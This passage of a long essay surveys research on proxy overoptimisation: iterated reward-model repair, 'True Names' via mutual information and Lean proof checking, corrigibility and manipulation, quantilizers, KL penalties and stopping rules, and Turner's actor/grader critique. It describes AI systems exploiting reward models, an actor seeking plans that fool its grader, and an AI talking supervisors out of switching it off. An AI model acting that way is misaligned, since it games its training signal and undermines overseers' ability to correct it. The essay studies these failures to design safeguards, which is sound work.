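These repairs enlarge the region in which the proxy is reliable, but a stronger optimiser may search beyond it. Whether that matters depends on whether developers can enlarge the region as fast as optimisers grow stronger.

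Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied repeated repair. In each of four rounds, they collected new comparisons of the latest language model's answers, trained a new reward model and optimised the language model against it. A reward model with 7 billion parameters provided the true scores, while the proxies trained in each round had 70 or 160 million.

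In the first round, the true score fell below zero once the KL divergence exceeded about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergences. The best results came from training each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far and restarting the language model from its original version each time. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained after the fourth in every variant tested.

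Restarting was important because overoptimisation was hard to undo. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued training the latest language model, it overoptimised again in the second round, and its average true score didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth. A better reward model may therefore fail to correct a system that has already learned to exploit a worse one.

The experiment is encouraging, but the optimiser never got stronger, because every round used a language model of the same size and the same number of training steps. The results therefore show only that repair can catch up with a fixed amount of optimisation. Monteiro Paes and colleagues calculated the highest average score possible at each KL divergence and found that best-of-n comes close to it, while common reinforcement-learning methods fall well short. Better training methods could therefore optimise the same proxy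 much harder without moving further from the original model. More data may not be enough to compensate, since its benefit grows very slowly under the law that Aouad and colleagues proposed.

To show that repairs can continue to work as optimisers get stronger, researchers would have to strengthen both together, over several steps, and find that the true value never falls under the pressure each new optimiser can apply. They would have to test each repaired reward model with attackers that weren't used in the repair. They would also need a measure of true value that doesn't share the proxy's errors. For some coding tasks, they can get one by running the program, but in most of the language-model experiments above, the judge was another learned model.

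Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved a result that could let developers do some of this testing before any training. Optimising a proxy multiplies each answer's probability by some factor. The resulting change in average true value equals the covariance, under the original model, between that factor and the true value. Developers who can obtain the true values of a sample of answers can therefore estimate whether a planned β would lower the average true value. The estimate would still miss errors too rare to appear in the sample.

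Nobody has yet published the full test. The closest results come from Bukharin and colleagues, whose two rounds of adversarial training took three times as much computing as ordinary training and gave two to three times as many steps of stable improvement. Further rounds brought hardly any gain. If the earlier rate had continued, the computing needed for repair would have been manageable.

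## Can an exact formulation of a value hold under any pressure?

A proxy with no errors would never need repair, because an optimiser would have nothing to exploit. In *Why Agent Foundations?*, Wentworth argues that such proxies exist, though many people assume they don't. He calls them "True Names", formulations that hold under heavy optimisation pressure, and says that people do find them, but so rarely that most have never seen it happen.

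### A leak that correlation misses

His example comes from electronic security. A device's stray radio signals can reveal its secrets, so engineers design it to make the correlation between signal and secret zero. A clever adversary still recovers information by using fourth-order statistics, which are averages of products of four terms, whereas correlation uses products of only two.

For example, suppose the secret is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3 or 4, and compare two possible signals.

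| Secret | Signal A | Signal B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1, 2, 3 or 4, equally likely |
| 2 | 4 | 1, 2, 3 or 4, equally likely |
| 3 | 1 | 1, 2, 3 or 4, equally likely |
| 4 | 3 | 1, 2, 3 or 4, equally likely |

Signal A has zero correlation with the secret, but anyone who knows the table can work out the secret from it. Let s and r be the secret and the signal, each minus its average of 2.5. The averages of s·r, s²·r and s·r² are all zero, as they would be if the signal were unrelated to the secret. The dependence first appears at the fourth order, where s²·r² averages 0.56 instead of the 1.56 expected if the two were unrelated.

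Mutual information takes every kind of dependence into account. It is the average of

log₂[p(secret, signal) / (p(secret)·p(signal))].

With signal A, each pair that occurs has a probability of 1/4, four times the 1/16 it would have if the secret and the signal were unrelated. The mutual information is therefore log₂ 4, or 2 bits, which is the whole secret. With signal B the ratio is always 1, so the mutual information is zero. However much computing power the adversary has, any result it calculates from signal B is equally likely under every secret, so its best guess is still right only one time in four.

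Engineers can produce signal B by adding a random key from 1 to 4 to the secret and subtracting 4 if the total exceeds 4. Neither the signal nor the key alone carries any information about the secret, but an adversary who learns both can undo the addition and recover all 2 bits. A commenter on Wentworth's post raised this problem, with the device's electricity use as the key. The engineers therefore need zero mutual information between the secret and everything the adversary can observe, taken together. Even then, the guarantee covers only the outputs they have thought of, so it would not rule out a leak through the device's vibrations if they had not considered them.

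### A target that withstands enormous searches

Computer-checked proof is a larger example. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. Lean is the most popular software for this among mathematicians. In a search for a proof of a given statement, the proxy is whether the checker accepts a file, and the true value is whether the file contains a valid proof. If the checker is sound, it accepts only valid proofs, so a longer search can't find an invalid proof that passes.

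AI systems now search on a scale that would expose a weak target. According to Hales, AI generated Anthropic's 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Alpöge found it with the company's AI, Claude. Nobody could read that much in a day, but computers could check it. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors and that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. One independent checker accepted the full proof in under half an hour.

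A proof checker is a program and can have bugs. Lean has had a soundness bug, the kind that can let a false proof through, and an AI rewarded for accepted proofs would have an incentive to look for another. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) therefore relied on several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages. Two of them come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof. Together, these checkers give much stronger protection than an ensemble of reward models, whose members often share errors.

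### The statement still has to be right

A proof checker guarantees the theorem as stated in the file, which may not be the theorem people wanted. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an attempted statement of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3. Lean accepts this statement as well-formed, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

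That mistake is fairly harmless, since nobody can prove a false statement. A mistake that makes the statement too easy to prove is worse. If someone wrote the condition as "n is at least 3 and less than 3", no number would meet it, and the theorem would have a valid one-line proof. A search rewarded for accepted proofs would find that proof long before it found one for the intended theorem.

Mismatches are common enough to matter. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and Xena reports that of the 290 with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI hadn't claimed that all the code did, but a reader who saw only that the code passed could easily have assumed so.

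The Riemann hypothesis was an unusually good case. It says that every zero of the zeta function, apart from the negative even numbers, has a real part of one half. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) gave a formal statement the year before the proof, and experts had carefully vetted the version in Mathlib, Lean's main library. Two independent tools then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly that statement. By contrast, the formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest of them. The best evidence that the statement was right was that an AI system had proved it.

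### What human values would need

A theorem concerns objects that people have defined exactly, and a proof is a finite file that a computer can read. Human values concern people and the world they live in. For these values to have a True Name, several things would have to be true:

- People's values would have to be definite enough for one formulation to be right and another wrong.
- The formulation would have to match those values closely in every situation an optimiser might bring about, including situations nobody has imagined.
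- An AI system would have to apply the formulation to the right things in the world, and keep doing so as its understanding of the world changed.
- People would need a way to recognise the right formulation without already having the true value written down for comparison.

Connecting a formula to the world is hard even in simple cases. In a comment on the post, Wentworth imagines a philosopher who mentions that Alice wants an apple and a researcher who tries to write this into a program. The researcher could represent the want as a utility function, which scores outcomes. But the function's inputs are variables in Alice's model of the world, so the researcher has to work out what makes one of them correspond to an actual apple and not just the sight of one. Researchers who try to formalise ethics therefore soon end up studying agents, goals and world models.

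It may not be necessary to write down the values themselves. Wentworth suggests that a "pointer" would be enough, meaning something from which the right formulation could be generated automatically. His example is nail-making, where competitive markets and makers' reputations led to good nails although nobody had a formula for a good nail. A commenter objected that this works only while factory owners aren't too clever and the economy isn't too irrational. Wentworth replied that we can learn these limits in advance from the theory of efficient markets. That is an advantage over a proxy that fails without warning, but a pointer to human values would have to keep working even when the optimisers are far cleverer than any factory owner.

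*Why Agent Foundations?* proposes recognising a True Name by looking at many instances of a concept and checking that they all yield the same abstraction. A definition of "goal" that fitted people but not bacteria or trained neural networks would be suspect. The "acid test" is to show, by proof and by experiment, that whatever meets the formal definition also has the other properties people expect of the concept. Wentworth compares this with the study of force in the 1660s. People could measure force by the stretch of a spring, but they could trust the concept because force, mass and acceleration turned out to have the same relationship everywhere.

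The test suits general concepts such as goals better than human values. If people's values differ, the abstraction they share may leave out much of what each person cares about. An optimiser would then neglect whatever was left out, as in the theorems about omitted features.

### Objections and replies

Garrabrant mostly agreed with the post but commented that robustness is a consequence of having a True Name and can't be its definition. Inertia makes things "robust to people trying to push" them, but that isn't what inertia is. Wentworth accepted this, adding that robustness might still be a sufficient condition. The distinction affects how researchers should search, because if they tried formulas and kept those that survived optimisation, they might end up with one whose errors were too rare for their optimisers to find. They need a separate reason to expect a formula to hold, such as a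 proof.

Another commenter argued that human values are irreducibly messy, and that any pointer to them would be messy too, because people have no clean way to separate their real values from their biases. Wentworth replied that everything looks messy before someone finds the right concepts. As an undergraduate, he had argued with his adviser that biology was too messy for some of their research goals, but he later decided he had been completely wrong. He would find it better evidence of messiness if many capable people with strong incentives had failed to find a clean formulation, but he thinks too few people have the necessary skill for that evidence to exist yet.

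This weakens the argument from appearances, but another version of the objection remains. Even if scientists found an exact description of how a brain forms its preferences, they would still have to decide which preferences an AI should act on. A person's present preferences may contradict one another or involve ghosts, as one commenter pointed out, and an AI that aimed for whatever the person would endorse afterwards could succeed by brainwashing them.

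The remaining objection is that exactness is the wrong goal. Nobody can confirm from a finite sample that mutual information is exactly zero. Engineers instead build a lead wall thick enough to bring it within some tolerance of zero. Wentworth replied that a proxy that is close to the true value everywhere loses little when maximised, as the second section explained. The problem is proxies that are close only in familiar conditions.

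An exact definition also helps engineers choose the tolerance. If a signal carries at most 0.0001 bits about the secret in the table, Pinsker's inequality limits the adversary's chance of guessing it to 25.6 per cent, compared with 25 per cent without the signal. If the adversary can collect 10,000 such signals with independent noise, the limit on the total information rises to 1 bit, half of the secret. Limiting correlation could not give this protection, because signal A has zero correlation with the secret and still reveals all of it.

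### Does deference have a True Name?

Because human values are hard to formalise, Wentworth suggests that the True Name of something simpler might do instead, such as "corrigibility", roughly an AI's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. The AI researcher Max Harms, whose agenda Wilbin describes, wants to train AI to defer to human control as its sole objective, with no moral values. *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (Cannell, 2022) proposes human empowerment as another stand-in, arguing that much of what people value follows from the general ability to get what they want.

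Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, doubts that empowerment or corrigibility has a True Name that would be useful for AI. Both concepts assume that the AI doesn't manipulate people, since an AI that could talk its supervisors out of wanting to switch it off would not really be deferring to them. But people can't say exactly how manipulation differs from good advice. Byrnes thinks they tell the two apart by tracing an action back to somebody's free will, which they imagine as having no cause. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, the action seems to start with Bob. In reality every decision has earlier causes, so this distinction will become less useful to an AI the better it understands people.

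He considers several replacements and finds a problem with each.

| Possible sign of manipulation | Byrnes's objection |
|---|---|
| The person wants something different from what they would have wanted if the AI had done nothing | Telling someone a plain fact can have this effect |
| The AI moves the person away from what they would conclude after unlimited reflection | The conclusion may not be well defined, and he knows no way to train an AI to care about it |
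| The person stops being an agent, defined as something whose ends are easier to predict than its means | Someone brainwashed into wanting paperclips could still pursue them cleverly |
| The AI tries to influence what the person ends up wanting | To explain anything difficult, an AI must care what the person ends up believing, and beliefs affect desires |

Wentworth argued in response that a True Name for corrigibility probably exists. A general intelligence solves a large problem by splitting it into smaller ones and handing these to parts of itself. If each part could overwrite the others' goals to advance its own, the system would never finish anything complicated. Any successful general intelligence must therefore have some way to stop its parts from manipulating one another, and all such systems may converge on one natural solution. He called the argument "frustratingly non-constructive"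 because it doesn't show what that solution is.

Byrnes replied that the human mind doesn't have such separate parts. Someone drying a wool sweater before going out keeps in mind the larger aim of looking nice, so they don't shrink it in a hot dryer. Wentworth countered that people often lose sight of the larger aim. Even if Wentworth is right about minds in general, the parts of one mind serve the same goals, and the whole can correct a part that goes wrong. People and an AI may have different goals, and the AI may be much more capable than the people who are supposed to correct it, so a solution that works inside one mind might not work between people and an AI.

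Other commenters thought Byrnes gave up too much. One defined deception without reference to free will, as an AI communicating falsehoods or partial truths that predictably give a person false beliefs, which the person then acts on in a way that serves the AI's preferences. This definition is clear, and an AI that avoided deception in this sense would be safer than one that didn't avoid deception at all. But an optimiser that can't mislead people can still search the accurate things it might tell them for those most likely to change what they want.

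## Can the optimisation be limited instead?

If nobody can write down the true value exactly and repaired proxies still contain errors, developers can accept an imperfect proxy and limit how hard an AI system searches for high scores. Cross and colleagues conclude from their theorems about catastrophic proxies that AI designs should limit optimisation pressure, because training before release can't be relied on to exclude every dangerous goal. Such a limit helps only if developers can tell where to set it and the system can still do useful work.

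### Choosing at random among the best options

The best-known proposal is the quantilizer, which the AI researcher Jessica Taylor introduced in a 2016 paper. It starts from a base distribution that people trust, such as the actions a human might take, weighted by how likely a human is to take them. The quantilizer ranks these actions by the proxy, keeps the best fraction q, and picks one at random, with probability proportional to its weight in the base distribution. When q is 1, it imitates the base distribution. As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximiser that considers only actions the base distribution might produce.

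MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked, gives the example of an AI that has to make money on the stock market. A maximiser might cause a market crash if that were profitable. Suppose human traders would choose a plan that crashes the market one time in a million. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would then choose such a plan at most one time in 10,000. The proof takes three steps:

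1. Let p(a) be the base probability of action a, and c(a) its hidden cost, which is never negative.
2. The quantilizer discards some actions and rescales the probabilities of the rest, so it chooses a with a probability of at most p(a)/q.
3. Its expected cost is therefore at most the sum of (p(a)/q)·c(a) over all actions, which is 1/q times the expected cost under the base distribution.

The proof doesn't depend on which actions are harmful. Even if every plan that crashes the market is among the most profitable, the quantilizer is only 100 times as likely as a human trader to choose one.

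Developers choosing q have to weigh higher scores against this growing risk. Suppose proxy scores under the base distribution follow a standard normal curve, and the proxy never underrates an action but overrates actions by 0.01 on average.

| Fraction kept | Average proxy score | Largest possible average error | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| 1 in 10 | 1.75 | 0.10 | 1.65 |
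| 1 in 40 | 2.34 | 0.40 | 1.94 |
| 1 in 100 | 2.67 | 1.00 | 1.67 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.37 | 10.00 | −6.63 |

The guarantee is highest when we keep about one action in 40. If we keep a smaller fraction q, the score rises slowly while the possible error grows in proportion to 1/q.

Taylor also proved that no other method offers a better guarantee if we know only the hidden cost's average under the base distribution. If a method makes some action t times as likely as it is under the base distribution, that action might account for the entire cost, and the expected cost would then be t times as high. We therefore have to limit t, and we get the highest score within that limit by making the top-scoring actions as likely as it allows and dropping the rest.

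A simpler method is to draw n actions and take the best. *Explained simply quantilizers* describes this as almost as good. Taking the best of 100 makes no action more than 100 times as likely as it is in a single draw, so the upper limit on expected harm is the same as for a quantilizer with q = 0.01. If scores follow a standard normal distribution, the average score is 2.51, compared with 2.67 for the quantilizer.

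### What the base distribution has to provide

The guarantee depends on how safe the base distribution is. If one human plan in a hundred were disastrous, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 might choose a disastrous plan every time. Developers also can't avoid the problem by giving every possible plan equal weight, because nearly all of them are useless and q would have to be tiny to find a good one.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examined proxies that can also underrate actions. Human traders may do some good that the proxy doesn't count, and this can hide their harm in the average. Suppose that 99 per cent of their plans are 0.1 better than the proxy indicates and the other 1 per cent are 10.9 worse. The average error is still only 0.01. But if the bad plans have the highest proxy scores, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 chooses only bad plans,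 and its average error is 10.9 instead of the 1.00 in the table.

Carey proved that quantilizing still gives the best guarantee when the proxy can't underrate an action by more than a known amount. If the proxy can overrate an action only by a limited amount but can underrate one by any amount, either imitating the base distribution or taking the top-scoring action gives a better guarantee. If neither kind of error has a limit, only imitation gives any guarantee.

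He then tested the method on three simulated tasks, using recordings of people playing as the base distribution. In one, a car has to reach a finish line, but the proxy rewards it for being far to the right. In another, a hopping robot should move forward, but the proxy rewards leaning forward. The third is a pinball game in which the player can score endlessly by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer doesn't want. Agents that maximised the proxy exploited it in all three tasks, and the quantilizers did better by the true standard.

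A quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat plain imitation on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks. The theory offered a guarantee only for pinball. Carey's quantilizers were neural networks trained to copy the best recordings, so copying errors may have cancelled out the small gains the theory allows. The results support quantilizing as an alternative to maximising a bad proxy, but they are weak evidence that it improves on human behaviour.

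### What a KL limit can promise

The KL penalty that developers of language models usually apply resembles quantilizing but protects much less well against rare disasters. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a KL divergence of 4.6 nats from its base distribution. Another policy with the same divergence could raise the chance of a market crash from one in a million to 38 per cent. This is possible because KL divergence is an average over outcomes, and making the crash 380,000 times as likely adds only about 13 nats in the 38 per cent of cases where it happens.

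If the true value has a fixed range, a KL limit bounds how far its average can fall. When the range is 0 to 1 and the divergence is K nats, Pinsker's inequality gives a bound of √(K/2). The bound is 0.1 at 0.02 nats, but at 2 nats it is 1, the entire range. Training often moves language models much further than 2 nats, so any protection they get from the penalty depends on the kinds of errors their reward models make. Without a fixed range, the theorem about heavy tails rules out even a weak general guarantee for the proxy score.

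Capping the score makes the penalty much more useful. With a penalty of strength β and scores from 0 to M, the best policy makes no action more than e^(M/β) times as likely as it was before optimisation. With M = 1 and β = 0.2, that factor is about 148, which gives the same kind of guarantee as a quantilizer with q = 1/148. With β = 0.05, the factor is about 485 million and the guarantee is almost worthless.

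### Some pressure is better than none

Marklund and colleagues proved that some optimisation of a proxy can be better than none, even when unlimited optimisation would be catastrophic. They call this result "Goldilocks' law".

The agent starts with the policies that look best to someone with no information about its environment or what people want, and gives each the same probability. It then maximises λ times the proxy reward, minus the KL divergence from this starting distribution, so λ measures the optimisation pressure. The theorem applies when there is some chance that these policies differ in value. In that case, however few bits of information about the true reward the designer can convey, some proxy within that limit and some λ above zero give a better average result than the starting distribution.

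When λ is tiny, the true reward changes in proportion to the covariance between proxy and true reward across the starting policies. A proxy therefore helps at first if that covariance is positive on average, meaning the proxy tends to favour the better policies. This is why the original railway proxy helped for a while when the crash was rare at the start, but did harm immediately from an equal start.

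Goldilocks' law proves only that a suitable proxy and a suitable level of pressure exist. It doesn't show whether a developer's existing proxy is suitable, how large λ should be, or whether the improvement would be noticeable. Developers need more information about the proxy's errors or the true value to find the right level.

### Knowing when to stop

Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule requires a known limit on the proxy's error. In the geometric picture from the second section, this limit is a maximum angle θ between the direction that improves the proxy fastest and the direction that improves the true reward fastest.

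The possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and each face the search reaches as it climbs turns it further from the proxy's direction. Let α be the angle between the search's current direction and the proxy's, and let θ be the largest possible angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's. The true reward's direction could then be as much as α + θ away from the search's, so the rule is to stop as soon as α + θ would exceed 90 degrees.

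For example, suppose θ is 30 degrees. If the first face turns the search by 50 degrees, the total is 80 and the agent can continue. If the next face would bring α to 70 degrees, the total would be 100, so the agent stops. Continuing might have been safe, because the true reward could lie on the same side as the turn, only 40 degrees from the new direction. The agent can't tell which side the true reward is on, and this caution accounts for much of the reward lost by stopping early.

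The agent can apply the rule by tracking how fast the proxy rises. The proxy's gain per unit of distance is proportional to cos α, and the agent should stop when this gain falls below sin θ times its full rate. The cutoff is 17 per cent of the full rate when θ is 10 degrees, 50 per cent at 30 degrees and 87 per cent at 60 degrees. Karwowski and colleagues proved that the gain never recovers as the search goes on, so this is the last point at which stopping is certain to prevent a fall in the true reward.

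The angle θ is hard to know. A commenter on Karwowski and colleagues' summary objected that Goodhart's law is about proxies that break down completely in new conditions, as in the nail factories, and that limiting the angle assumes this won't happen. The objection is largely right. The rule works for any true reward within the angle, but a developer who has tested only ordinary behaviour can't be sure that the angle is small once unusual behaviour is included. Another commenter doubted that training a language model resembles this steady climb through a solid. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the method mainly where avoiding a decline matters much more than performance, and suggest collecting more data about the reward whenever the rule requires stopping. They also found that declines were less severe for agents that gave less weight to the distant future, which is another way to limit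 a search.

Neth's "chill optimization" doesn't require knowing an angle, only a sense of whether things are getting better or worse. But the effects of optimisation may take time to appear. In his example of happiness and beauty, if optimisation starts at (3, 3) and uses up the spare budget first, people who notice the decline only after happiness has risen 0.3 units past the point where the true value peaks lose 0.31 units of true value. They lose 0.90 if they notice after 0.5 units.

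People may also misjudge the effects of optimisation. Neth points out that a natural disaster could lower the true value while the optimisation was helping, and an unrelated improvement could presumably hide harm caused by the optimisation. Legal or institutional rules may also keep a policy going even when people know it is failing. His method is therefore best suited to slow, reversible changes whose effects show up quickly.

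### Does "less optimised" just mean "worse"?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks whether a less optimised outcome is simply a worse one. It is if the proxy is exactly right. A quantilizer would then give up true value for no reason, since the average value of the top 1 per cent of options can't exceed the value of the best one.

When the proxy may be wrong, an outcome that scores lower on the proxy can be better by the true standard. Choosing at random helps when developers don't know which options the proxy overrates. If they knew how likely each kind of error was, they could work out the expected true value of every option and take the best. Suppose one of 10,000 equally likely actions does 100 units of hidden harm and the rest do none, so the average harm is 0.01. A maximiser that picks the harmful action does all 100 units of harm, whereas a quantilizer with q = 0.01 does at most 1 on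 average. A penalty for unusual actions wouldn't help if the agent still chose one fixed action, because that action might be the harmful one.

*Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* (Gillen, 2023) develops this answer. "Soft optimisation" means any method that favours high scores without maximising them. Gillen proposes measuring how reliable the proxy is under ordinary conditions and letting the system optimise harder only as that reliability improves. The "target" in the title is the range of value descriptions that are good enough to use. If developers can tolerate an average loss of 0.1 from the proxy's errors, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 can use any proxy whose average error is at most 0.01. With q = 0.001, the average error must be at most 0.0001, and as q approaches zero, so does the permitted error.

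The AI also doesn't need a full account of human values. Developers could describe what they want from one task, such as running an experiment, and leave the AI uncertain about everything else. It would then avoid strange outcomes because it couldn't be confident that they were good. Uncertainty may be easier to teach than values, because a simple rule such as "be less sure about situations unlike those in training" covers many cases. In Gillen's version, this uncertainty stays fixed while the AI works, so it can't reason its way to false certainty about what people want.

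In his calculations, the best policy is exactly a quantilizer when developers know a limit on the proxy's average error. When they have a more detailed measure of reliability, the best policy sometimes also avoids the highest scores, because the estimates there are too noisy. Fischer, benjaminko and colleagues (2023), in *AISC team report*, took up the same idea that uncertainty about goals can motivate soft optimisation.

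Measuring reliability is the weak point. Gillen mentions a theoretical guarantee that an image classifier's error is at most 16 per cent, when its actual error is about 1.8 per cent. A developer who relied on a guarantee that loose would have to set q about nine times higher than necessary. Separate test data would give a tighter limit, but only if the test labels reflect the true value.

### Many choices

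The quantilizer's guarantee applies to a single choice. In the stock market example, the chance of a crash was at most one in 10,000 per plan. If the AI picks a new plan every day, the chance of at least one crash in 10,000 days could reach 63 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for human traders.

The risk grows even faster when harm comes from a combination of steps. Suppose a disaster takes six steps, each of which a person would take one time in ten, independently. People complete all six one time in a million. A quantilizer that uses q = 0.1 at every step will complete them every time if each harmful step ranks in the top tenth. The disaster can then be up to 10⁶ times as likely as it is with people, rather than 10 times.

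Developers can avoid this by quantilizing over whole plans, so that the factor of 1/q applies only once, but they lose most of the benefit. Suppose a plan has 100 independent steps, each with a standard normal score. Choosing each step from the top 1 per cent of its options gives an average total of 267. Choosing a whole plan from the top 1 per cent of plans gives an average total of only 27, because very few ordinary plans are good at every step.

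Gillen suggests generating a plan one step at a time, with each step depending on the earlier ones, so that the finished plan still has the right overall probability. This would make planning easier without weakening the guarantee, though it wouldn't recover the lost score. A commenter doubted that developers could often split up plans this way without approximating.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) describes an agent whose observed reward is wrong in a few states of its world. The agent wanders at random until it has visited every state, then picks one at random from those with a high observed reward and stays there. If 5 of 1,000 states with a high observed reward are corrupt, it ends up in a corrupt one only 0.5 per cent of the time. Its average loss becomes small when corrupt states are rare. However, visiting every state first would be dangerous in a world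 where some states are irreversible.

### Would anyone keep the limit?

A quantilizer's limit on harmful actions also applies to brilliant ones. If one human research plan in a billion would lead to a cure for some cancer, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would choose such a plan at most once in ten million attempts. Gillen roughly compares a quantilizer with q = 0.001 to the best of a thousand people. Such a system would be useful for many jobs, and he hopes it could help with alignment research. But it would lack much of what people want from a superhuman AI, the ability to do things no human knows how to do. Marklund and colleagues likewise regard reducing risk without losing capability as an open problem.

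Developers would therefore be tempted to loosen the limit. Each tenfold cut in q raises the average score but multiplies the possible harm by ten, and a company could keep the gains while the public bore most of the harm. Competitors who dropped the limit would have better products until something went wrong. A commenter on Gillen's post worried that each small loosening of the limit would seem harmless and that people would recognise the dangerous level only after passing it. Gillen agreed that the temptation was real, but thought a limit calculated from the proxy's reliability would be slightly harder to justify changing than one picked by hand.

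Training a quantilizer is also an open problem, according to one of the people behind a proposal for risk-averse AIs, who discussed it on Forethought's newsletter. That proposal gives an AI diminishing returns from larger gains, so the AI still maximises expected utility. Drawing several answers from a language model and keeping the best is easy, but training an agent that reliably limits its own planning is much harder.

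Even a well-built system might hand its task to an unlimited one. This is a familiar objection to satisficers, agents that accept anything above a fixed score, because building a maximiser is a very effective way to reach that score. MIRI argues that quantilizers are less vulnerable, since they would rarely delegate to a maximiser if doing so were rare in the base distribution. That answer works better for a trading system than for an AI that does AI research, because human AI researchers write and run powerful optimisers as part of their job. The risk also builds up over repeated choices, and one unlimited successor could permanently undo the protection. Gillen accepts that quantilizers don't always avoid this problem, and his best guess at a remedy is to penalise plans that would gain much more power than a quantilizer should have.

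## Does a good agent need values that survive maximisation?

Even a quantilizer ranks its options by a score. In a 2022 series of essays, the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that people don't decide this way and that a good AI doesn't need to either. If he is right, researchers can stop looking for a score that survives maximisation, because a well-made agent would never maximise one.

### What it means to value candy

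Turner sees a value as an influence on decisions that operates only in some situations. He and his collaborator Quintin Pope call these influences "shards". Someone who values candy might have thousands of small rules in their brain, built up over a lifetime. One rule makes them reach for candy when they see it. Another makes them plan to get some when they are hungry, low on sugar and able to find it. A third makes their mouth water if they hear the word "candy" while hungry.

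A person would still value candy if they lost the mouth-watering rule, or if their rules were a little stronger or weaker or applied at a different level of hunger. But if flowers replaced candy in all the rules, the person would eat flowers when hungry. Many different sets of rules still amount to valuing candy, and Turner doesn't think it makes sense to call any of them perfect.

These rules respond to a situation by pushing towards an action, and they needn't score whole futures. Turner therefore calls maximising them a "type error", a programmer's term for applying an operation to the wrong kind of thing. A search for whatever most excites the candy neurons would probably find a bizarre stimulus, not a future full of candy. For the same reason, he doubts that his brain contains a True Name for his values, the kind of exact formulation that Wentworth hopes for.

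Turner concedes that people who talk about maximising their values often just mean doing as well as possible by what they care about. One objection is that an agent that plans has to compare futures. If it can compare any two futures in a finite set, and its preferences never run in a circle, some score represents those preferences, so the instruction to maximise it has a definite meaning. Turner's point is strongest for agents whose influences conflict or don't apply in unfamiliar situations, which probably includes most people.

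### The actor and the grader

Turner mainly criticises a design in which an "actor" proposes plans for making diamonds and a "grader" predicts how many diamonds each plan would produce. Developers train the actor to find the plans with the highest grades. If the training works perfectly, the actor's goal is to get high grades, so it has a reason to look for plans that the grader overrates.

The actor can do this without tampering with anything. Suppose the grade is whatever Albert Einstein would have said after thinking about the plan for a while. The actor would then look for a plan that would have misled Einstein.

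Turner compares this to a mother whose son is misbehaving at school. She could make him care about what she would judge to be hard work, or about working hard. If he cares about her judgement, it has to withstand every plan he can think of, but if he cares about working hard, he has no particular interest in her mistakes.

Turner argues that an AI that cares only about evaluations of diamonds has a different goal from one that cares about diamonds, rather than a slightly inaccurate version of the same goal. He imagines two people who are fanatical about diamonds, one preferring pink and the other white. He expects that both would still make diamonds if they became superintelligent, but that the AI that cared only about evaluations would not. He was about 95 per cent confident that nobody would train a grader that could withstand an equally intelligent actor, and about 90 per cent confident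 even if the grader were somewhat smarter than the actor.

He doesn't object to all grading. Developers can reward a system during training without making it care about the reward, and a person can pick the best of a few plans without caring about the ratings. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend the day with their brother and chooses the one that sounds most fun isn't optimising for a grade. They would be if their only aim in life were to find the plan they would rate most fun.

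### Why an agent might avoid fooling itself

An agent that cares about diamonds can also misjudge a plan. Turner argues that it still has no reason to seek out its own mistakes:

1. The agent chooses plans by how many diamonds it expects them to produce.
2. Deciding what to think about next is also a choice, so the agent makes it in the same way.
3. Suppose it could study a scheme that a superintelligence had designed to be irresistibly persuasive. It predicts that doing so would leave it convinced but without many diamonds.
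4. It therefore works on better ways to make diamonds instead.

If the agent studied the scheme, it might give it the highest possible rating. But the agent gives a low rating to studying the scheme, so it doesn't study it. Turner gives the example of a man who is kind except in one holiday home, where he becomes abusive towards his wife. If he knows this about himself, he will stay away from the house.

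The agent still makes ordinary mistakes, and how many depends on how widely it searches. Turner illustrates this with a raffle whose winner takes whichever prize seems best. One prize is a book worth 10, whose value the winner estimates with a standard deviation of 1. The others are widgets worth 1 each, whose values the winner estimates with a standard deviation of 4.

| Number of widgets | Chance of taking a widget |
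|---|---|
| 2 | 3% |
| 10 | 13% |
| 100 | 68% |
| 1,000 | 99.6% |

Turner says he usually considers three plans at most, which would put him in the first row. But the number of plans someone consciously considers may be misleading. If the same faulty judgement has already discarded a thousand others, the last row is more accurate. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah made a similar point in reply to Turner. Choosing among two or three plans isn't safe in itself, because a capable agent's shortlist isn't random, and we need to know how it was selected.

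### Would you harm your brother?

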